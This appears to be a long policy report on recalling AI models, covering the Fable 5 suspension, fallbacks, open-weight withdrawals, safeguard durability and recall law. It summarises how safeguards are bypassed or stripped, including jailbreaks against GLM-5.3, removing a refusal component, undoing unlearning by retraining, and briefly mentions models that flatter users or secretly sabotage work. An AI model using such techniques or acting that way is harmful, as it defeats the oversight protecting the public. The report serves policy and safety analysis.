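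Companies also have reasons to delay. A shutdown reduces their revenue and damages their reputation, and customers may leave for a rival whose model may be just as risky. In June, the company wanted to keep its model running but faced a government deadline to withdraw it. A developer that discovers a fault on its own has no such deadline.

Some of this preparation appears in what Anthropic announced on Fable 5's return. It already kept Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It then set up a team to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock and promised to start countermeasures at once in the most severe cases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, based on four questions:

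- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools do not?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Such a scale might have given Anthropic and the government something more definite to argue about on 12 June. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question. But the scale covers only ways round a model's safeguards, so it would not apply to a model that flatters its users or secretly sabotages their work. The announcement also leaves out the parts of the plan that people need most in a shutdown: when Anthropic would withdraw a whole model on its own initiative, who would decide, and what customers should do in the meantime.

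### What a shutdown leaves behind

By the evening of 12 June, people had been using Fable 5 for three days and had its output on their own computers. Anthropic said that the payments company Stripe had used it to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, according to Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter for Claude's users. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for writing faulty software, Stripe would still have had to check that code or undo the changes.

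An attacker would also keep anything the model had revealed, such as a weakness in a bank's software. Anthropic can search its stored records for such conversations and warn the bank. But it deletes the records after 30 days, so an investigation that began in mid-July would have found nothing from launch day.

Nor could Anthropic withdraw any model distilled from Fable 5's answers. At most, the shutdown stopped people from collecting more of them.

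A company may also be unable to switch off copies of its model that run in separate installations. The US military runs versions of Claude on its classified networks. In April 2026, during a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk, Anthropic told a court that it has no "kill switch" for these copies and cannot see how people use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Earlier in the dispute, the government's lawyer did not contest that Anthropic was unable to alter the copies. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update them without permission, although it was still carrying out an audit, as S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports.

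If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in one of these versions, it could therefore switch off the public copies within hours but could only ask the Pentagon to switch off its own. In a recall, a classified copy of Claude is more like a model that a bank runs in its own data centre than a hosted one. The Pentagon does at least know where its copies are, and Anthropic knows whom to contact about them.

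### When switching off does harm

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to be unable to switch off these copies. It had argued in court that the company might disable its technology or change the model's behaviour during a war if it thought the military was crossing its ethical "red lines", according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, the Trump administration addressed this worry in a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system their people rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do to America's allies what the memorandum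 forbids suppliers to do to the United States.

There is a good case for the rule. Soldiers who rely on a model to identify incoming missiles could die if it stopped working during an attack, and few people would want a private company to be able to cause that by itself. But the developer is often the first to learn that a model is faulty, perhaps because it sees the same fault with other customers. If the model began to mistake airliners for missiles, a delay in switching it off could also kill people.

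The memorandum allows a company to disable a system with the government's approval, so an agency and its supplier could agree beforehand whom the supplier should call, how quickly that person must reply, and what staff will use instead. Without such an agreement, the approval requirement, which is meant to prevent sabotage, could delay a necessary recall.

Sudden shutdowns may also drive customers towards models that are harder to recall. After 12 June, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight", and other European politicians called for AI systems of their own. The quickest way for a government or company to protect itself is to download an open-weight model, which nobody else can switch off. That would be a reasonable choice for each of them, but a recall of a dangerous model would then reach fewer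 users. Developers and governments therefore have a practical reason, besides fairness to customers, to reserve full shutdowns for serious faults and to explain each shutdown.

Losing Fable 5 did limited damage, but losing an established model could do far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up scientific facts, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either model. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw models that thousands of other products rely on, and that withdrawing a model used in some industries could lead to deaths.

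### Fallbacks and drills

Customers can reduce the harm from losing a model by choosing a substitute beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a person. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers require such plans in their contracts with customers whose work affects people's safety.

After the suspension, Gartner advised companies to list every process that used the missing models and rank each one by how important it is, how independently the AI acts, whether mistakes can be reversed and how much the work depends on that particular model. A company might let a weaker model summarise meetings but have its engineers review security flaws until the original model returns. Gartner also advised against automatically accepting the supplier's substitute, because it may make more mistakes, refuse different requests or use other software differently.

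The software for switching between models can be fairly simple. A program called a router sits between a company's applications and the models, and sends each request to whichever model is available. ServeTheHome, a site about computer hardware, recommended using a router for important automated work, but asked what would happen if several leading models went offline together.

A customer could lose both a model and its fallback in at least two ways. If the models share a fault, the developer may have to withdraw older versions as well. A government may also act against a whole company. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using any of Anthropic's models, so an agency whose fallback for one Claude model was another would have lost both. Using a second supplier protects against this but costs more, because staff have to test every important task on both companies'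 models. For work on which lives depend, the last fallback should be a person or a system that doesn't use AI. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that in some areas it may be safer not to rely on AI in the first place.

A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. A company can test one by disconnecting its main model during a quiet hour and seeing what breaks. It might find that the substitute can't read its documents, or that the only person who knew how to do the job by hand has left. The drill also lets staff practise switching back, which is easy to forget. When Fable 5 returned, the software company Cosmic reminded its customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any work it had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they changed it.

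Recalls are rare, but drills for them also help a company handle ordinary breakdowns, which are more common. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5's return, a fault at a supplier caused errors for Copilot's users for four and a half hours. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), nearly a third of requests to Fable 5 failed at the worst point, and users could avoid the problem by choosing another model.

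## What can be taken back once the weights are out?

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published an open-weight language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test that the company required before release, so the deployment was unapproved. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

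Anthropic could cut off Fable 5's users within hours because the weights had stayed on servers that it or its partners controlled. Microsoft could only delete its own download page, which stopped new downloads from there. Copies people had already downloaded kept working because a downloaded model runs without connecting to its developer's servers.

### One copy is enough

Anyone who still has the files can upload them again, and thousands of people can then download them. To remove a model completely, a developer therefore has to get every holder to delete it. Suppose that *n* people have a copy and that each independently deletes it with probability *d*. The chance that no copy survives is

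*d*^*n*

If a developer has licensed a model to ten companies and each is 99% likely to comply with a recall, the chance that all ten comply is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If 1,000 strangers have downloaded the model and each is equally likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies would survive.

Real downloaders would comply much less often. Still, deleting 99% of the copies could prevent most of the harm if it comes from careless or casual users. It would prevent very little if the harm comes from a few determined people, because they are the most likely to keep the model.

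Some people keep copies of models so that nobody can withdraw them. Pirate Face lists open models for download through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another. Its claim that its links "can never be taken down" is exaggerated, because a download fails if nobody is still sharing the file, but anyone with a complete copy can start sharing it again. A volunteer takes a simpler approach, storing 15 models and components from other developers on Hugging Face itself, in an account called *backups*.

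Many copies are also in use on private machines, which would keep running them even if every download site deleted its files. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 internet-exposed computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models. Their scan lasted almost ten months and missed protected machines, and some of the machines it found appeared only briefly.

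### What happened when companies tried

| Model | Attempted withdrawal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta sent takedown notices after a leak | Copies kept circulating |
| WizardLM 2, 2024 | Microsoft deleted it within hours | Users uploaded it again |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway deleted its page | Volunteers put a copy on the same site |
| Image models of real people, 2025 | Civitai banned them | More than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face |
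| VibeVoice, 2025 | Microsoft disabled its code page after misuse | Volunteers kept copies |
| Gemma, 2025 | Google removed it from one website | Developers could still use and download it |
| Mage-Flow, 2026 | Microsoft removed its pages | Users shared copies |
| A derivative of GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hugging Face removed it | Similar derivatives stayed up |

Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked sites including GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies and links, but it couldn't recover the files that people had already downloaded. In July it published a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download, so most people no longer had much reason to look for the leaked version. As with rice 601, permission did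 more than removal to resolve the problem, although Meta gave permission to use a new model rather than the leaked one.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the American company Runway published in 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported finding sexual abuse images of children in the public collection of image links used to train it. They recommended withdrawing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its page for the model on Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, so law-abiding developers had to repair them, and volunteers soon put up a copy under a new name. The deletion did not affect copies that people had already saved, including any used to make abuse images.

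Google made a narrower withdrawal in autumn 2025, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, had invented a sexual assault allegation about her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It said that the site was for developers and that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, and the weights stayed public. The removal was probably the most useful thing Google could do quickly, because it took Gemma away from the people most likely to mistake its answers for facts, though it didn't make the model more truthful.

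Microsoft has had the same experience more than once. It released VibeVoice, which turns text into natural-sounding speech, in August 2025 and disabled the code page the next month, saying people had used the program in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. The volunteer behind the Hugging Face backups account still maintains a copy of a 7-billion-weight version. Less is known about the removal of Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image generator. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short online notice, says users responded by sharing other copies, but it gives no reason for the removal.

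These cases probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is, because journalists write about models that come back. An obscure model may disappear when its developer deletes it, and nobody would report that.

### What removal still achieves

The clearest evidence that removal reduces supply comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. By July, journalists at 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

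If the two counts are comparable, about one model in seven reappeared on the new site. The share still in circulation may be higher, since people also exchange files privately. Use may have fallen less than supply, because people probably reposted the most popular models first. Nobody appears to have measured how often people used these models before and after the ban.

Removal mainly deters people who won't go to much trouble. Many would download a model from a well-known site with one click but wouldn't search message boards for a copy that might contain a virus. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He says determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but offering ready-made versions to everyone goes further.

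Hugging Face enforces its rules unevenly. In July 2026, it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, has strong hacking abilities, and in early October Hugging Face took down a version that its uploader had advertised for "offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 version without safeguards from the same uploader, who claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one and not the others.

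Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that will simply answer anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, argues that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Such a model has legitimate uses, such as security testing. But if Hugging Face judges models only by how they are advertised, an uploader can keep the same weights online by writing a blander description. Hugging Face could instead test what the models do, but Casper and colleagues point out that this is expensive for a site with so many of them, especially if the tests include trying to retrain each one.

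Other companies can make a withdrawn model less useful even though they can't delete it. A payment company can stop serving a website that sells access to the model, as the pressure on Civitai suggests. An app store can remove an app built on it, and most phone users won't install the app any other way. These measures work against businesses, which need customers and a bank account, but do little to stop a hobbyist from running a copy at home.

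Cloud companies have more influence over large models. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a typical gaming graphics card. Someone without expensive hardware would have to rent it, and a cloud company could refuse to run a recalled model if it knew the customer was using one. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is, for now, mostly a risk from people with money and expertise. That protection weakens as smaller models improve and hardware gets cheaper.

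The developer of a withdrawn model also stops fixing faults and answering questions, and new software may not support the model. Users therefore tend to move to something newer, but those who keep the old model for harmless work miss security fixes.

### Holding the weights back for a while

Little can be done after release, so developers have looked for measures to take beforehand. The simplest is staged release, or widening access step by step, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3.

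Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 weaknesses in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

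The delay gave the maintainers of that software some warning, but the safeguards were easy to bypass. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques had worked against them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so they have an interest in this comparison. The finding is still plausible, because anyone with the weights can try as many attacks as they like without losing an account.

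If a host had received this report, it could have strengthened its filters the same day, but Z.ai could only publish a better version, which nobody had to install. Staged release therefore helps only with faults that testers find before the last stage, and two weeks is a short time to find them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Software filters out documents on, say, making viruses more infectious, and the developer trains the model on the rest. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement on research priorities, call this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

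The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 experiment. Its researchers, including Casper, trained models from scratch on data with some biology filtered out, then tried to teach them that biology. The models resisted thousands of steps of further training (each step is a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of text). They did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

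Casper and colleagues describe several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a relevant text, their model answered questions about it effectively.
- Results vary. Another team found that filtering had not worked in OpenAI's gpt-oss.
- Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the attacker's main difficulty may be finding suitable text.
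- Filtering seems to work for broad technical subjects but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to be rude or to help with a crime.

Filtering is also a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that can't recognise a weakness in a program can't help fix it. If Z.ai had filtered out everything useful to attackers, GLM-5.3 would probably have found far fewer of the 2,436 weaknesses on its list.

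### Safeguards that resist retraining

Most models learn some dangerous things, and their developers then train them to refuse harmful requests, but that training is easy to undo. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses, and that removing that part makes the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

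Researchers are trying to make safeguards more durable. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful material, then adjusts the weights so that the harmful ability returns as slowly as possible. In a related approach, called unlearning, the developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

The inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but results are much worse when other researchers attack them. Casper and colleagues know of no method that has withstood more than several hundred steps of retraining in such tests. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored supposedly forgotten knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. Methods that last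 longer tend to make the model worse at other things.

A skilled team can also strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no technical knowledge can then download. A safeguard that defeats 99% of attackers may therefore protect the public only until one of the remaining 1% shares a modified copy.

A newer idea is to store a dangerous ability in a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the published weights, so an attacker would have nothing to unlock. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this only in small models.

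### Weights that need a key

The only built-in measure that would allow a true recall is to publish weights that don't work without the developer's continuing help. Casper and colleagues discuss three versions:

| Method | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware locking | The model runs only on a secure chip that checks whether it has permission | Users need special hardware |
| Encrypted weights | Users hold a scrambled model, and only the developer can put their questions into a form it can process | Current methods handle only tens of millions of weights |
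| Split model | Users run most of the model, and the developer's server runs the rest | Messages between the two slow it down, and attackers may be able to rebuild the missing part |

In each case, the developer could recall the model by refusing permission, declining to convert more questions or switching off its server. None of these methods is ready for the most capable models. Gpt-oss-120b, for instance, has more than a thousand times as many weights as the encryption methods can practically handle. Hardware locking also fails if an attacker copies the unprotected weights from a single machine, because that copy would run anywhere.

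These methods would also take away much of what people want from open weights. A hospital that chose R1 so that no supplier could cut it off would gain little from a model that its developer can shut off. Casper and colleagues count releases that use these methods as possible stages on the way to a full release, not as open-weight in the usual sense. They might suit a bank that wants to keep its data on site and doesn't mind depending on the developer.

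### The case for holding back

People who want limits on open-weight release point out that a developer can later publish a model it has withheld but cannot take back one it has published. The developer also knows less about the risks at release than it will later, because users may find new ways to train the model or connect it to tools that make it more dangerous. Waiting therefore has value, because the developer can learn more while keeping both options open.

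In Tse and colleagues' framework, a company that hosts a model can tolerate a more dangerous ability than one that publishes the weights, because the host can rely partly on monitoring and account bans. They propose judging an open-weight model by the most harmful thing a well-resourced group could make it do after retraining. If that crosses a "red line", such as serious help with a biological weapon, the developer should suspend the release. If the danger becomes clear only after release, the framework provides no way to recall the model and relies on hosting sites, other companies and society to respond.

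They also warn that small risks add up. If each new model makes an attack only slightly easier than the one before it, every release might look acceptable on its own, even though ten of them together would make the attack much easier.

Toh and Jain go further and would never let the public download the most capable models. Their critics reply that this would give a few companies and governments control over a technology that everyone depends on. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, one of Casper's co-authors, considers preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

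### The case for openness

Supporters of open release argue that irreversibility matters only if the release adds much marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

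Open models have since become far more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Publishing a leading open model therefore gives attackers abilities that were new only a few months ago, but keeping one model closed may delay them by only a few months unless other developers hold back too.

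GLM-5.3 shows how useful such a delay can be. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's tests, the model built working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. In the meantime, the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Finding a weakness doesn't fix it, but restricting access clearly gave defenders a head start.

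Open models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators used the open model GLM-5.2 because commercial models had refused to help. Safeguards on commercial models can't easily distinguish an investigator studying an attack from a criminal planning one. Investigators can also use an open model to examine confidential evidence without sending it to another company.

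The evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators would struggle to link an attack to a privately run model, and a month is not long for a major attack to be planned, carried out and traced.

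Lambert returned to the question at the end of October, after a rush of serious software weaknesses that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also sees the extra repair work as a sign of "the system working". The number of disclosed weaknesses is weak evidence about open models in particular, because defenders who search with AI also produce disclosures, and many of them use closed models.

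Others think the argument about release is becoming irrelevant. According to an article in Lawfare, everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a computer on their desk. The article describes keeping dangerous models from criminals as "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their computer systems. Better security is worth having under any policy. But the argument about release still matters for some kinds of danger, because a few months' delay can be valuable even if the model gets out in the end.

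Both sides of this dispute also have commercial interests. Dario Amodei, who favours caution, is chief executive of Anthropic, which earns money from models that others can't download. Jensen Huang wants more open American models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run them and has moved to buy Hugging Face. These interests are a reason to prefer measurements that outsiders can repeat, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

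The case for holding back is stronger for biology than for hacking. A software company can fix a weakness and quickly update millions of computers, so a short delay can do lasting good. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. Biology is also where filtering the training data has worked best, and few users of an open model need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. A developer could therefore leave that material out and still publish a model that is useful for almost everything else.

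## Who can order a recall, and who bears the cost?

The European Union has a law that lets it order the recall of a general-purpose AI model. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 it used export rules to bar foreigners from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. These powers apply to companies that supply models, but cannot be used to delete copies that other people have downloaded. Who pays for the damage depends on other laws, contracts and insurers.

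### Recall powers in the European Union

Because the AI Act treats AI systems separately from general-purpose models, it has one procedure for recalling systems and another for models.

For systems, the first duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it as soon as the provider has reason to think it breaks the Act's rules. The provider must also tell distributors and deployers. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

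Article 79 covers cases where an authority acts:

1. A national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, has good reason to think that a system presents a risk, and evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it there.
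4. The authority tells the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must take similar measures.

For models, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers good enough commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

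The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until then, Article 20 applies to few systems, and national authorities can use Article 79 mainly against practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.

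Article 93 also covers developers of open-weight models, but the Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do about weights on other people's computers. The developer could delete its own download page and publish a warning, and the Commission could hardly fine it for not deleting copies it has no control over.

### Export rules as a recall power

American export rules control which foreigners may receive certain goods and technology. The Commerce Department usually publishes a new restriction before it takes effect, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Commerce had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

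The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

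Lawyers have raised several objections, the most basic of which is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

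The restriction was also much broader than the danger the regulation addresses, which is military intelligence in a limited set of countries. Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign national, including a Canadian accountant or its own foreign researchers. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Commerce could argue that access is equivalent to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, are themselves controlled technology. That argument is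 more plausible, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

Rozenshtein explains that the weights fit the export rules best because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left the servers, so controlling them would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from working on the model, including some who might have been needed to fix it.

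These objections are strong, but a court might still have sided with the government. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that judges give the government leeway on national security. It adds that commentators expected an earlier Pentagon measure against Anthropic to fail in court, but the case was still going on months later. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

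Export rules are even less suited to open-weight models. They exempt software that is widely and publicly available, and published weights may qualify. A developer could then escape the control by publishing the weights, which also makes the model impossible to recall. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Companies that rent out powerful computers are one likely chokepoint.

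The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has a slower but better-established power to order companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images its stores had collected for facial recognition. These orders came out of settlements after long investigations of unfair or deceptive business practices, so they would be little use against a model that someone might use for a cyberattack within hours.

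### What the voluntary framework adds

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order aims to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing. The National Security Agency leads work on classified tests of hacking ability, which determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government can examine a covered model before its release.

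Officials finished the framework in early August and refused to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that neither state of the art nor national security risk had been defined. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear who may see the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

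A review before release can make a recall unnecessary, since officials can raise a problem before anyone depends on the model. But the framework is voluntary, so any order to withdraw a model would need authority from another law, such as the export rules.

The export order gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites this as evidence that officials now decide when companies may release leading models, although the executive order expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

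Just Security makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer. Both criticisms seem right. An American company that saw Anthropic lose two models overnight will probably cooperate, but a foreign developer planning to publish its weights has much less to fear. The scheme may therefore apply most strictly to the models that are easiest to recall.

### Should officials act first?

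A government that waits for proof may act too late, because someone who learns how to get round a model's safeguards can copy what it reveals within minutes. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless), an export lawyer sets out the argument that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards.

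Officials may also have evidence they can't show the public or even the developer, such as an intercepted message from a foreign spy. A hosted model is easy to switch back on, so a mistaken order lasting one day does much less damage than a successful attack on a power grid.

The argument against leaving this to officials' judgement is that they can be mistaken or biased. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that Commerce acted without published criteria and against a company the administration was already fighting in court. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and no independent party had to resolve the disagreement before the models went offline. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give early access to one party and deny it to another, or hold back a company's model while a competitor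 releases its own.

Secrecy also makes it harder for everyone else to plan. Tech Policy Press suggests testing the framework by asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could tell which models it covers. Officials could keep the hacking tests classified and still publish a rough threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Just Security warns that withdrawing models case by case, with no binding process, will make allies doubt whether they can rely on American AI.

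The US Constitution may also limit recall orders. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme for them should include free-speech protections anyway. American courts are especially wary of orders that block publication in advance, so an order against releasing weights would probably face closer scrutiny than one against hosting a model.

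An emergency order can be both fast and fair if it is short. Officials could suspend a model immediately on reasonable suspicion and give the developer the evidence within a day or two. They would then have to persuade a judge to extend the order. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. If a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, a mistaken order costs them $60 million when a judge cancels it after three days and $360 million when it lasts 18 days.

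People on different sides already accept much of this. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that an outside assessment finds too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. How much evidence the government should need is a harder question, and the bills before Congress differ on it.

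### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, none of the main proposals was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated a fourth, which leaked in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its main terms.

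| Proposal | What would trigger a block | Who would test the model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A finding that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need before release | Independent organisations | The Commerce Department |
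| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Unacceptable danger; for an emergency order, "serious and immediate danger" | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the developer may pay | A court, at the government's request |

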